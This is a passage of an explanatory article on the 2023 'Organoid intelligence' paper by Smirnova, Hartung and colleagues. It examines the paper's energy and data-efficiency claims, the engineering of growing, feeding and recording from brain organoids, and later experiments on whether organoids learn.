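# The 2023 "Organoid Intelligence" Paper by Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and Colleagues

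## What did the paper propose, and why compute with brain tissue?

Organoid intelligence (OI) is a proposed field of research in which scientists would grow small cultures of human brain cells, connect them to computers and train them to store and process information. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023), a lead article in *Frontiers in Science*, named the field and set out a plan for building it. The paper has 21 authors, with Lena Smirnova first and Thomas Hartung last, as senior author. The authors knew of no one who had used brain organoids as learning systems, and they did not report training any themselves.

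Smirnova, Hartung and their colleagues want to compute with living tissue mainly for its efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and people often learn from a handful of examples where a machine needs thousands or millions.

### Neurons, stem cells and organoids

A neuron is a nerve cell that passes signals to other cells. When its inputs push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse along a thin fibre called the axon. The axon ends at a synapse, a narrow junction with the next cell, where the pulse releases chemicals (neurotransmitters) that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has on the order of 10,000 input synapses. Synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on their activity, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity and think underlies learning and memory. This plasticity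 makes brain tissue interesting as a computer because the signals a network processes can also change the network.

Living human brain tissue is hard to obtain, so researchers make it. They take an adult cell, often from skin, and reprogramme it into an induced pluripotent stem cell (iPSC), which can develop into other cell types, including neurons. Shinya Yamanaka and John Gurdon shared the 2012 Nobel prize for discovering that mature cells can be reprogrammed in this way. Researchers first grew the resulting neurons in monolayer cultures, which are flat sheets of cells in a dish. A brain organoid is a three-dimensional culture whose cells partly organise themselves and pack together almost as densely as in real brain tissue.

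The Johns Hopkins group's organoids are each under half a millimetre across and have fewer than 100,000 cells. Smirnova and colleagues put this at roughly one three-millionth the size of a human brain. Other laboratories have grown organoids of 3 to 5 millimetres and kept them alive for more than a year. Besides neurons, organoids can contain glia, the brain's supporting cells. One type of glia wraps axons in myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up electrical signals. About 40% of the axons in the group's organoids have myelin, compared with about 50% in the human brain. The cells fire spontaneously and respond to stimulation.

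These features make organoids more brain-like than a monolayer, but in 2023 it was not known whether they also make organoids better at computing. The authors say that nobody had yet shown how the myelin affects an organoid's function, and that organoids lack the regional layout and circuitry that higher brain functions need. The one earlier experiment they describe as resembling their vision, in which neurons learned to play the video game Pong, used monolayers.

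### What "organoid intelligence" means

The paper defines OI as an effort to use the "self-assembled machinery" of brain organoids "to memorize and compute inputs". The authors chose the name to present OI as a complement to artificial intelligence. AI research tries to make computers more like brains, whereas OI research would try to make a brain culture more like a computer.

The paper's definition of learning requires less than the word "intelligence" suggests. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023) says in its glossary that an organoid has learned if it shows a particular response pattern to a pattern of stimulation more often than before, and retains that change. The paper also warns that words such as "cognition" and "sentience" do not carry over directly from people to cell cultures. Hartung set a similarly low bar in *My dream is for AI and brain organoids to explore each other's*, an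 interview with the publisher's science writer, Liad Hollender. He thought that repeating the Pong result with organoids would already count as OI, although a useful tool would look very different.

### The authors, the workshop and their interests

Eighteen of the 21 authors have a post at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, in departments including biostatistics, engineering, neuroscience and bioethics. The other three are Alysson Muotri of the University of California, San Diego, Jens Schwamborn of the University of Luxembourg, and Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind the Pong experiment.

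Hartung came to the subject from toxicology. He directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing, which had developed brain organoids to study how chemicals and drugs affect the brain. He told Hollender that people used to ask him whether the organoids were thinking. He answered that they were too small and, with no input or output, had nothing to think about. Later he began to wonder what would happen if researchers gave them input and output.

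The name "organoid intelligence" (OI) was in use a year before the paper came out. Johns Hopkins held a workshop on 22–24 February 2022 to form an "OI community", which led to a statement of aims called the Baltimore Declaration. Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues (2023) report in *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* that the first speaker was Fred Fenter, chief executive editor of Frontiers, which publishes *Frontiers in Science*. He explained that an article on OI would be among the first in this new flagship journal, and the participants had already seen an early draft. The journal lists the manuscript as received on 11 August 2022, more than five months after the workshop.

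Frontiers also helped pay for the workshop, together with the Doerenkamp-Zbinden Foundation and the Johns Hopkins engineering school, and Frontiers staff edited the manuscript. Hartung holds a chair that bears the foundation's name and is field chief editor of another Frontiers journal, on AI. Karl Friston and Gary Miller, both from other universities, reviewed the paper. Frontiers therefore sponsored the new field as well as publishing the paper, though these ties do not make any of the paper's figures wrong.

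Several authors declared commercial interests. Hartung is an inventor on a Johns Hopkins patent for producing brain organoids. The university licenses it to AxoSim, a New Orleans company, and Hartung receives a share of the royalties. He and Smirnova also consult for AxoSim. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, owns shares in it and is an inventor on related patents. Schwamborn and Muotri each co-founded a company that works with brain organoids and hold a stake in it. Two internal Johns Hopkins awards funded the research.

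### The efficiency argument

The argument has two parts, one about power and one about data, which the authors then multiply together.

The authors compare the brain's power use with that of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that was the world's fastest in June 2022. Frontier reached 1.102 exaFLOPS, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, and drew 21 megawatts. They put the brain at an estimated 1 exaFLOPS on 20 watts. Because the speeds are nearly equal, they credit people with a million times better power efficiency, "albeit while performing quite different tasks".

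Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues compare how much data people and machines need to learn to tell whether two things are the same or different. They write that people learn this task from around 10 training samples and honeybees from around 100, while machines failed with 10⁶ samples in 2011 and with 10⁷ in 2018. This gives people a second advantage over machines, by a factor of more than 10⁶.

Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It trained on 160,000 games, and a person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play that many. The training ran for four weeks on 50 graphics processors and used about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules, which they equate with the energy an active adult's metabolism uses in a decade.

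They conclude that if a person and a machine spend the same time on each sample, the machine needs 10¹⁰ times more energy to learn a new task. They do not show how they calculated this, and multiplying two advantages of 10⁶ would give 10¹², not 10¹⁰. They most likely used two other figures from the same passage, 10⁶ watts for a typical machine-learning cluster and 100 watts for a whole human body.

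| Machine | Human | Power ratio | Multiplied by 10⁶ for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster, 10⁶ W | Whole body, 100 W | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Cluster, 10⁶ W | Brain, 20 W | 5 × 10⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Frontier, 21 MW | Brain, 20 W | about 10⁶ | about 10¹² |

Only the first row gives the published figure exactly. The spread between the rows shows how much the answer depends on which machine one picks and whether one counts the body.

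### Problems with the energy figures

Frontier's speed was measured with LINPACK, a standard test in which the computer solves a large system of linear equations. The brain's exaFLOPS figure is an estimate, and the paper labels it as one. Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so any such figure depends on a theory of which features of a neuron's activity count as computation. Converting the brain's storage into computer units can also produce very different results. The paper's table lists the brain's memory as 2.5 petabytes, but it also lists 125 trillion synapses that can store 4.7 bits each, which works out to about 73 terabytes, some 34 times less.

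The choice of task matters just as much. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calls it a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same cognitive task, and gives the example of sorting or summing a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. An hour of brain activity at 20 watts uses 72,000 joules. A processor that draws 100 watts (a figure assumed here for illustration) and finishes in 100 microseconds uses 0.01 joules. The machine is about seven million times more efficient on this task, and the choice of task can shift the comparison by a factor of a million in either direction.

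The AlphaGo example also contradicts the assumption of equal time per sample. Four weeks of training for 160,000 games is about 15 seconds a game, while the imagined human player takes two hours. AlphaGo's training used about 250,000 joules for each game in its data. Two hours of human life at 100 watts uses 720,000 joules, or 144,000 if one counts only the brain. The energy used per game is therefore roughly the same, and the human advantage is needing fewer games. Even that advantage is modest when measured in energy, and nothing in the example comes near a factor of 10¹⁰. If AlphaGo's training took as much energy as ten years of human metabolism, it took about as much as a person who spends ten years becoming a Go master.

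A real energy gap remains for large general-purpose models. In the National Geographic article *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, Agarwal (2025) gives an estimate of just under 1,300 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A brain at 20 watts would take about 7,400 years to use that much, so the training used roughly 370 times the energy a brain uses in its first 20 years. But a company trains such a model once and can then copy it as often as it likes. Nobody knows how to copy what one organoid has learned into another, and Agarwal notes that no two organoids behave alike.

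### Problems with the data figures

The figure of 10 samples for humans is plausible, but its reference leads to a paper on a compact transformer, a type of neural network, apparently because of a numbering error. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) provides better support. It cites an experiment in which people needed about six examples on average to work out a fairly hard rule, that one shape is the mirror image of another. The best of the paper's own networks was still close to chance on that problem after a million examples.

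The machine figure of 10⁷ comes from a companion paper by the same three researchers, whose results were more mixed than "insufficient" suggests. They trained convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, on 20 million pictures of simple patterns, starting afresh ten times for each setting. The networks often learned to tell whether the patterns were the same or different when the images were small, but with larger images more than half of the attempts never rose above chance. When the task was to tell whether the patterns in the same pictures lay side by side or one above the other, the networks learned almost at once. The 10⁶ data advantage therefore applies to one unusually hard task and one family of networks, trained from scratch.

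It was also out of date when the OI paper appeared. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues took a convolutional network that could already recognise objects in photographs and trained it on 28,000 examples of each problem in the same family. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems, including the same-different ones. Not counting the photographs, the network was given about 3,000 times as many examples of each problem as the human figure of 10.

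The comparison depends on whether earlier learning is counted. Funke and colleagues point out that a person who learns a visual rule from a few examples has had a lifetime of seeing. If that experience isn't counted for the human, earlier training shouldn't be counted for the machine. A good reply comes from a study cited by Ricci and colleagues, in which newborn ducklings picked up the idea of sameness from a single example, with hardly any prior experience. The way a duckling's brain is built must account for much of this ability. That supports the claim that brains are efficient learners, but it helps the case for OI less, because an organoid has neither a lifetime of seeing nor the duckling's evolved anatomy.

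Later networks have narrowed the gap further. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* that some pretrained transformers could apply the same-different rule to unfamiliar kinds of image with nearly perfect accuracy. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) showed in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* that convolutional networks could also generalise the rule when trained across many tasks so that they learned how to learn.

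The fairest comparison with the human experiment is to give a general-purpose model a few examples and no further training. Fu, Lee and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), using one to nine examples from the 23-problem set. People clearly beat every model tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those models are now several generations old. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues showed newer models two pictures that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and labelled both with the same made-up name. The models then had to choose whether the name also fitted a picture with the same pattern in new shapes or one with the old shapes in a different pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture with the same pattern every time. This test is closely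 related to the same-different task, since the model has to detect which objects match in size or colour.

The newer models are still uneven. On a harder relation, equality of number, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 82.5% of the time. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini picked the size or colour pattern in only 32% of trials until the researchers told it to reason step by step. In *VRIQ* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, leading models averaged 34.6% on problems that involve picturing objects in three dimensions. Still, the best current systems can learn some abstract visual relations from as few examples as a person needs, so the OI paper's claim that machines need a million times more data no longer holds for tasks of this kind. But these systems were first trained on far more data than any person sees or reads, and small networks trained from scratch still need many examples.

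### From brains to organoids

Even a perfect comparison between brains and computers would not show how much energy computing with organoids would take. A brain's 20 watts powers a complete organ that a body feeds, warms and cleans. An organoid needs an incubator, a supply of nutrients, and electronics to stimulate it and record from it. Smirnova and colleagues concede that the power demands of any OI system would be very different from those of a human body, "especially considering the energy footprint of modern cell culture", and that their comparisons only illustrate how efficient the brain is. They are less careful in the list of key points at the head of the paper, where they write that biological computing could "only require a fraction of the energy".

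Cultured cells provide a little evidence on data efficiency. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024) reports that neurons in a dish improved more at a simulated game than standard learning algorithms did, given the same number of samples. However, it also says that energy use is difficult to compare directly.

The paper's figures have sometimes been repeated without its caveats. In July 2025, Agarwal told National Geographic's readers that "data from the Johns Hopkins research" suggested biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by "1 million to 10 billion times". These are the 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ in the 2023 paper, which come from calculations about humans and supercomputers, not measurements of organoids.

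## How would the organoids be grown, supplied, wired and read?

Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues planned a system in which pumped fluid would feed an organoid, electrodes around it would pass signals in and out, and software would interpret the recordings. In 2023 these parts existed mostly as separate prototypes. The organoid would also need about 100 times as many cells as existing organoids, which would make it harder to feed and to record from.

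### Growing the tissue

The group wants to scale up its organoids, now under half a millimetre wide, from fewer than 100,000 cells to about 10 million. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* estimates the theoretical memory of a current organoid at 800 megabytes. This is roughly the paper's estimate for the whole brain divided by three million, not a measurement of what an organoid stores.

The authors also want a realistic share of glia, because these supporting cells help change the connections between neurons during learning. Microglia, for example, remove unused synapses, and oligodendrocytes make myelin, a sheath around the axon. An electrical pulse jumps between gaps in the sheath instead of recharging the whole length of the axon. The authors say this raises conductivity about a hundredfold and expect it to improve computing. The benefit may be small at first, because even at half a metre per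 second, a typical speed for a thin axon without myelin, a pulse crosses a half-millimetre organoid in a millisecond.

The group reports myelin on 40% of axons, but other laboratories may not match that figure. Sun, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bioengineering innovations for neural organoids with enhanced fidelity and function*, write that myelin-making cells are still difficult to obtain in realistic numbers, even after long culture. Researchers also have to add microglia separately, because these cells come from a different layer of the embryo than nerve tissue, and nearly all recipes begin by steering every cell towards nerve tissue.

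Another Johns Hopkins team has come close to the size target. Kshirsagar, Mnatsakanyan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi‐Region Brain Organoids Integrating Cerebral, Mid‐Hindbrain, and Endothelial Systems*, separately grew organoids resembling the cerebrum, organoids resembling the midbrain and hindbrain, and organoids made of blood-vessel cells. They fused the three kinds on day 20 and kept the result until day 60. Popular Science's *Biomedical engineers grow whole-brain organoid* reports that the finished organoid has 6–7 million neurons. It also has some of the regional variety that the 2023 organoids lacked.

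Building computers from organoids would require the organoids to be alike, and they are not yet. Kshirsagar and colleagues scored the reproducibility of their organoids at 68% on average across the cell markers they tested. Sun and colleagues report that careful recipes now give a consistent mix of cells from batch to batch, but that getting the cells to arrange themselves consistently is still a significant challenge. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Organoids*, say that organoids' electrical activity depends heavily on procedure and is hard for other laboratories to reproduce. They also find that the most reproducible and scalable methods tend to produce less realistic tissue, which is a problem for OI because it needs realism as well as reproducibility and scale.

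### Feeding a larger organoid

Most brain organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to diffuse in from the surrounding liquid. They reach a depth of about 300 micrometres, and cells deeper than that begin to starve.

Diffusion can supply cells up to 0.3 millimetres from an organoid's surface, so it reaches every cell in an organoid 0.5 millimetres wide. If that organoid has 100,000 cells, one with 10 million cells at the same density has 100 times the volume. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its width, so the larger organoid is 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, times as wide, which makes it 2.3 millimetres across. Its radius is 1.16 millimetres, and the part deeper than 0.3 millimetres is an inner sphere with a radius of 0.86 millimetres. That inner sphere takes up (0.86/1.16)³, or about 41%, of the volume, so diffusion would fail to supply about four million of the ten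 million cells.

Smirnova and colleagues propose to make up for the missing blood vessels with microfluidic perfusion, in which pumps push fluid through tiny channels to deliver oxygen and nutrients and remove waste. One way to make the channels is to print a scaffold around a material that later dissolves and leaves hollow tubes. Parallel channels arranged in a square grid would have to be about 0.4 millimetres apart to keep every cell within 0.3 millimetres of a channel.

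The channels would also carry chemical signals, since neurons respond to chemicals as well as to electricity. Researchers could release glutamate, which excites neurons, or GABA, which inhibits them, at one spot in the organoid. They could use dopamine and other neurotransmitters in the same way to alter synaptic plasticity.

Several laboratories have added vessel-forming cells to organoids to grow real blood vessels in them. But Qian (2026), in *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids*, argues that the resulting networks barely carry any flow. Many of the tubes are dead ends, and no pump or heart drives fluid through them. They are also usually less than 5 micrometres wide. Resistance to flow is inversely proportional to the fourth power of a tube's radius, so halving the width makes it 16 times harder to push fluid through. Culture medium also carries much less oxygen than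 blood, which would limit the supply even with good flow.

Some results are more encouraging, though none solves the whole problem. Fumadó Navarro, Crilly and colleagues state in the title of a 2025 paper that built-in vessel networks "mitigate core necrosis", the death of cells at the centre. Vessel cells may help their neighbours through chemical signals even when they carry little flow, and Kshirsagar and colleagues found such signalling in their fused organoids. *Human in vitro models of neurovasculature* (2025) describes another experiment, in which vessels grown on a chip did connect to a flow but reached only about 40 micrometres into the organoid.

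Transplanting an organoid into a rodent's brain works best, according to Qian, because the animal's own vessels grow in and bring blood under pressure. But that is little use for a computer in a dish, for which slicing is more practical. In a slice 500 micrometres thick, no cell is more than 250 micrometres from a surface, and sliced organoids have kept producing new neurons for at least 150 days. However, the slices thicken, so researchers have to recut them every month, and each cut could destroy some of the connections that store what a trained organoid has learned.

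Pumped systems are the closest to the 2023 plan. *Modeling perinatal brain injury with human brain organoids* (2026) describes one that sent a slow, steady flow past midbrain organoids, which improved oxygen supply to the core and reduced cell death. Qian reports similar gains from soft materials with channels through them. However, even a soft scaffold can distort how the tissue organises itself, and many of the devices hold a single organoid and use custom-made plumbing. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* (2025) lists syringe pumps, rotary valves, peristaltic pumps and flow sensors among the parts needed to feed organoids on an electrode array.

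### Keeping it alive

A trained organoid would be useful only while it stayed alive and active. In August 2026, Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard reported keeping organoids alive for more than five years. The previous record was 694 days. According to Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record*, the team examined 34 organoids at eight ages between six months and five years. The cells went through molecular stages resembling those of a human brain before birth and in the first years of life. Some of the laboratory's organoids are now seven years old.

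The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the long-lived organoids began to lose neuronal signals at about one year and kept losing them. The team then moved a separate set of organoids, at 70 days old, into a culture medium with less glucose and with salt levels closer to those in the body. At one year, all the organoids in the new medium showed strong bursts of electrical activity, while none in the old medium did. The activity was still present at two years. For computing, that figure is therefore more relevant than the organoids' total lifespan, and it is longer than a training experiment needs.

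Arlotta's team also found that old cells "retain a memory" of their development. When the researchers mixed precursor cells from old and young organoids and prompted them to make neurons, the old ones skipped the early stages and went straight to later types. OI needs a different kind of memory, one that records inputs rather than a cell's age.

The Harvard organoids also suggest that the diffusion calculation is optimistic. Each has more than a million cells and is about the size of a peppercorn, so it is several millimetres across. At the density assumed above, a million cells would fit into a sphere about 1.1 millimetres wide. Large organoids seem to be more loosely packed than small ones, so one with 10 million cells would probably be wider than 2.3 millimetres and have more of its volume beyond the reach of diffusion.

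### Electrodes around the organoid

A microelectrode array (MEA) is a set of tiny electrodes that can stimulate nerve cells and record from them. Most arrays are flat, rigid chips designed for single layers of cells. A round organoid touches such a chip over only a small area. Kim and Ryu (2026) note in *Recent Advances in Microelectrode Array Interfaces for Organoids* that the recordings come mainly from the underside of the tissue.

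The Johns Hopkins group designed a soft shell inspired by the electrode caps that doctors use to record brain waves from the scalp. A thin film carrying electrodes folds itself around the organoid. The recording shown in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* came from three channels on an organoid about 500 micrometres wide.

Engineers have since built electrode meshes that enclose nearly all of an organoid. Northwestern University's *Living ‘Mini Brains’ Meet Next-Generation Bioelectronics* (2026) describes a rubbery mesh that starts flat and buckles into a three-dimensional cage. One version covered 91% of an organoid's surface and had 240 electrodes, each 10 micrometres wide. Holes in the mesh let nutrients in and waste out. The team picked up only local signals with 8 or 32 electrodes, but with all 240 it recorded waves of activity that crossed the whole organoid. The mesh can also stimulate chosen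 regions. City University of Hong Kong's *Full-coverage 3D Neural Interface Unlocks Whole-organoid Mapping of Human Brain Activity* (2026) adds that the organoid grows inside the mesh, which keeps it in close contact with the electrodes.

Other designs are better suited to long recordings or larger organoids. Stanford's *‘Kirigami’ electrodes unfold new horizons for brain organoid research* describes a hammock-like electrode that recorded from organoids for months, apparently without disturbing their growth, but it breaks if touched with a pipette. Ozaki, Ohta and colleagues (2025), in *360° size-adjustable microelectrode array system for electrophysiological monitoring of cerebral organoids*, placed eight movable probes, each with eight electrodes, around an organoid. Their system fits organoids about 1 to 3.7 millimetres wide, which includes the 2.3 millimetres calculated above.

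Electrodes covering the surface would not record from the whole organoid. Smirnova and colleagues write that each electrode picks up cells within 20–80 micrometres. Electrodes also detect slower voltage waves from further away, but those waves blend the activity of many cells. The table compares the best case, 80 micrometres, with the limit on diffusion.

| Organoid width | Cells at constant density | Volume too deep to feed by diffusion (over 300 µm) | Volume too deep for surface electrodes (over 80 µm) |
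|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 100,000 | 0% | 31% |
| 1 mm | 800,000 | 6% | 59% |
| 2.3 mm | 10 million | 41% | 81% |

### Probes inside the organoid

Researchers can reach deeper cells by putting electrodes inside the tissue. The 2023 paper considers Neuropixels, silicon probes that neuroscientists use mostly in mice and rats. Neuropixels 2.0 has four needle-like shanks, each 10 millimetres long and 70 by 24 micrometres in cross-section. In an organoid 1 millimetre wide, about 500 electrodes would touch the tissue, and the probe could record from 384 of its sites at a time. The authors estimate that the probe would displace about 1.5% of the organoid's volume and that about 14% of the cells would be close enough to detect.

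The share of cells within reach falls quickly as the organoid grows, because the length of the shanks inside the tissue grows with the organoid's width, while the volume grows with the cube of the width. In an organoid 2.3 millimetres wide, only about 2.6% of the cells would be within range of the same probe. The probe would also miss most of those, because most neurons are silent most of the time. The authors note that even the best probes detect fewer than 1% of the neurons near them.

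Probes can damage the connections that researchers want to study, and researchers have to add fresh medium without moving the probes. In rats and mice, probes often record for 150 days or more with little loss of signal, but work on organoids is at an earlier stage. *High-density extracellular recordings from the interior of intact brain organoids* (2025) reports a robot that inserts a dense probe within minutes and starts recording at once. *Magnetically reshapable 3D multi-electrode arrays of liquid metals* (2025) describes softer, liquid-metal electrodes that caused no significant loss of living cells over two weeks.

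### Using light, and the problem of writing

Researchers can use light to record from single cells without inserting anything into the organoid. They can make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and then film the organoid. One technique scans the tissue with a long, thin beam and can image a volume hundreds of micrometres wide about a thousand times a second if few cells are active at once. This technique suits the present organoids better than the larger ones. Smirnova and colleagues see recording with light as a way to explore how organoids behave and to help design better electrodes, but probably not as the final technology.

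Sending signals to chosen cells, or "writing", is harder than reading from them. When a neuron fires near several electrodes, each records a pulse with a slightly different shape, and software can often use those shapes to tell one cell from another. Electrical writing has no equivalent way to separate cells, because the current spreads through the tissue and can excite any cell or passing axon in its path. Researchers therefore largely do not know how many cells they have activated. Light is more precise. A holographic projector can make selected neurons fire if they carry light-sensitive proteins called opsins, but it can write to far fewer cells in a given time than a microscope can read.

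Even if stimulation could be aimed precisely, nobody knows what pattern of firing should represent a given input. The authors hope that a coarse signal will do, since a cochlear implant conveys speech with 10 to 22 electrodes and one bionic eye used 24. But those implants connect to a brain that already has areas for hearing or sight and can learn to interpret a crude signal, whereas an organoid has no such areas. The authors also propose connecting a brain organoid to a retinal organoid, which would turn images into nerve signals. Methods for growing a mature, light-sensing retina are still inefficient, but the authors suggest that engineered light-sensitive ion channels could replace its light-detecting cells. They say they are still far from a system that can reliably change the connections between neurons in a chosen way.

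The device closest to the complete 2023 design appeared in August 2026. In *3D µEFPocket for Multimodal Communications with Brain Organoids*, Wang, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) built a thin, soft pocket that wraps around an organoid, delivers chemicals through tiny channels, stimulates the organoid electrically, and allows electrical and optical recording. When they released glutamate at one place, single neurons responded there and activity spread through the network. They could aim the chemicals to within hundreds of micrometres and time them to within seconds. Neurons signal in milliseconds, so the chemicals are better suited to setting the state of a region than to sending it fast-changing data.

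### Turning recordings into results

Smirnova and colleagues want to apply machine learning to the recordings to learn how an input changes the organoid and how that change affects its output, such as its play in a game of Pong. The machine learning analyses the organoid but does not train it. Backpropagation, the standard method for training an artificial network, adjusts every connection directly, which the researchers say is impossible in an organoid.

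The analysis would start by reducing the amount of data. Neighbouring electrodes often record overlapping activity, so a method such as principal component analysis can replace hundreds of channels with a few combinations of them that preserve most of the variation. Other programs would then search those combinations for changes over time and separate real patterns from noise. Further programs would locate the parts of the organoid that responded to the input and measure how they changed.

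Researchers would next need to find out which groups of cells influence which others. If two regions fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Neuroscientists call the correlation functional connectivity and the directed influence effective connectivity. To estimate effective connectivity, the authors suggest dynamic causal modelling, in which researchers write down several possible wiring schemes, calculate the activity each would produce, and see which best fits the recordings. A final set of models would relate changes in the tissue to the output.

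These methods can extract useful information, but they can also mislead. *High-density extracellular recordings from the interior of intact brain organoids* describes a program that learned to distinguish healthy organoids from ones carrying Alzheimer's mutations with 100% accuracy. The recordings clearly contained information about the tissue, but recognising a type of tissue is easier than working out what it has computed. A powerful program might also learn to solve a task by itself from the signals passing through an organoid, so researchers would need controls to show that the organoid had contributed anything.

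The recordings would also be very large. An array that samples 1,024 channels 20,000 times a second, at two bytes a sample, produces about 41 megabytes a second, or 3.5 terabytes a day. The authors want to borrow a solution from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Detectors at its Large Hadron Collider produce far more data than anyone could store, so automatic triggers examine each event as it happens and keep only the promising ones. An OI system would send the organoid separate stimuli, look for coordinated responses across many channels, and save only those. If it sent one stimulus a minute and kept one second of data after each, it would save about 59 gigabytes a day.

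However, a trigger discards whatever its designers did not think to look for. Organoid researchers have nothing comparable to particle physicists' detailed theory of what ordinary collisions produce. A slow change in an organoid's activity between stimuli could be a sign of learning, but this kind of trigger would delete it. The authors plan to compare several versions of the data reduction to find the best compromise. They also suggest the simpler alternative of collecting less data by designing each experiment around a well-defined question.

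## Have organoids been shown to learn, and could they serve medicine?

Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues want this equipment to test whether an organoid can learn. The main evidence from later experiments is that feedback improved organoids' performance at a simple task for a few minutes, and that electrical stimulation seems to have changed a few neurons' firing for up to three hours. Medical researchers could use the second effect even if organoids never become useful computers.

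### What counts as learning

*Organoid intelligence (OI)* defines learning as a lasting increase in a particular response to a stimulus. It sets no minimum time, so a change that lasts a minute might qualify. Taken literally, the definition also excludes habituation, one of the simplest kinds of learning, because a habituated response becomes less frequent. *Assembloid learning* describes habituation as ceasing to respond to a stimulus that has proved harmless.

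Researchers can test for learning in an open loop or a closed loop. In an open loop, they stimulate the tissue and record its response. In a closed loop, the response also changes what the tissue receives next, as a driver's steering changes what the driver sees. Open-loop tests can show that a response carries information about the input, or that repetition changes the response, but they give the tissue no feedback on whether its response was useful.

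Backpropagation cannot train an organoid because it requires knowing the strength of every connection and being able to reset it. A program compares the network's answer with the correct one, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and changes the strength of each connection, w, by −η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size. An organoid of 100,000 cells would have 100 million synapses even if each cell had only 1,000, and nobody can measure or set them one by one. Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues also rule out "local energy-based schemes", which calculate each change from nearby activity but still require someone to make the change.

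They therefore favour reinforcement learning, in which the tissue reorganises itself and researchers only give feedback on the result. It is unclear what could serve as a reward for tissue that has no body and no needs.

### Learning from feedback: Pong and pole balancing

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues grew monolayers of human or mouse cortical neurons on an electrode array and connected them to a simplified game of Pong. Stimulation at eight electrodes indicated the ball's position, and activity in chosen areas of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, predictable stimulus after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. Rallies grew longer within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions.

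Kagan's team based this form of feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that nervous systems act to make their inputs more predictable. Karl Friston, who proposed the theory and reviewed the OI paper, co-authored the Pong study. The result fits the theory but does not establish it. The OI paper also mentions a rival idea, that networks change their activity to avoid being stimulated.

In Pong, a fixed rule turned neural activity into paddle movements, so the improvement must have come from the cells. But these were grown in monolayers, and Hartung's minimum standard for OI was the same result in organoids.

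The closest attempt came from the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Ash Robbins, David Haussler and colleagues connected organoids grown from mouse cells to cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart must move left and right to keep a pole upright. A reinforcement-learning program chose the electrical training signals. Most organoids did better with these signals than with randomly chosen ones or with none, so stimulation alone does not explain the improvement. However, the organoids depended on a program that was itself learning which signals worked.

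AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) calls this the first rigorous academic demonstration of goal-directed learning in brain organoids. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part, argued more broadly in Neuroscience News' *Brain Organoids Learn to Solve Tasks* that the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue, because the tissue learned without dopamine, senses or a body.

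The news agency UNB reports that after the organoids trained for about 15 minutes and rested for 45, their performance was back at its starting level. Whether they learned in the OI paper's sense depends on how long a memory must last to count. Haussler suggested that longer-lasting learning might need organoids that combine several of the brain regions involved in learning.

### Computing without feedback: Brainoware and Braille

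In 2023, a team led from Indiana University described Brainoware, a system that used a human organoid as a "reservoir". In reservoir computing, a complex network transforms an input, and researchers train only a simple program that reads the result. The team converted recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels into patterns of stimulation, and the program had to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. Accuracy rose to about 78% over two days of training.

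The program did the final sorting, but the organoid seems to have contributed to the improvement, because accuracy did not improve when the team gave organoids a drug that blocks synaptic plasticity. Even so, the Johns Hopkins group did not count Brainoware as learning. In *Organoid intelligence for developmental neurotoxicity testing* (2024), Alam El Din, Shin and colleagues discussed Brainoware but wrote that studies with organoids "have not demonstrated the capabilities of learning or memory". A year later, the group cited the Santa Cruz work as successful goal-directed learning.

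In the Braille experiment reported in October 2026, the researchers did not try to train the tissue. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) describe an earlier version in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across 26 raised letters, ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. The researchers divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and measured four features in each, such as how strong the contact was and when it peaked. These features determined the number, strength, length and timing of the pulses at an organoid's eight electrodes.

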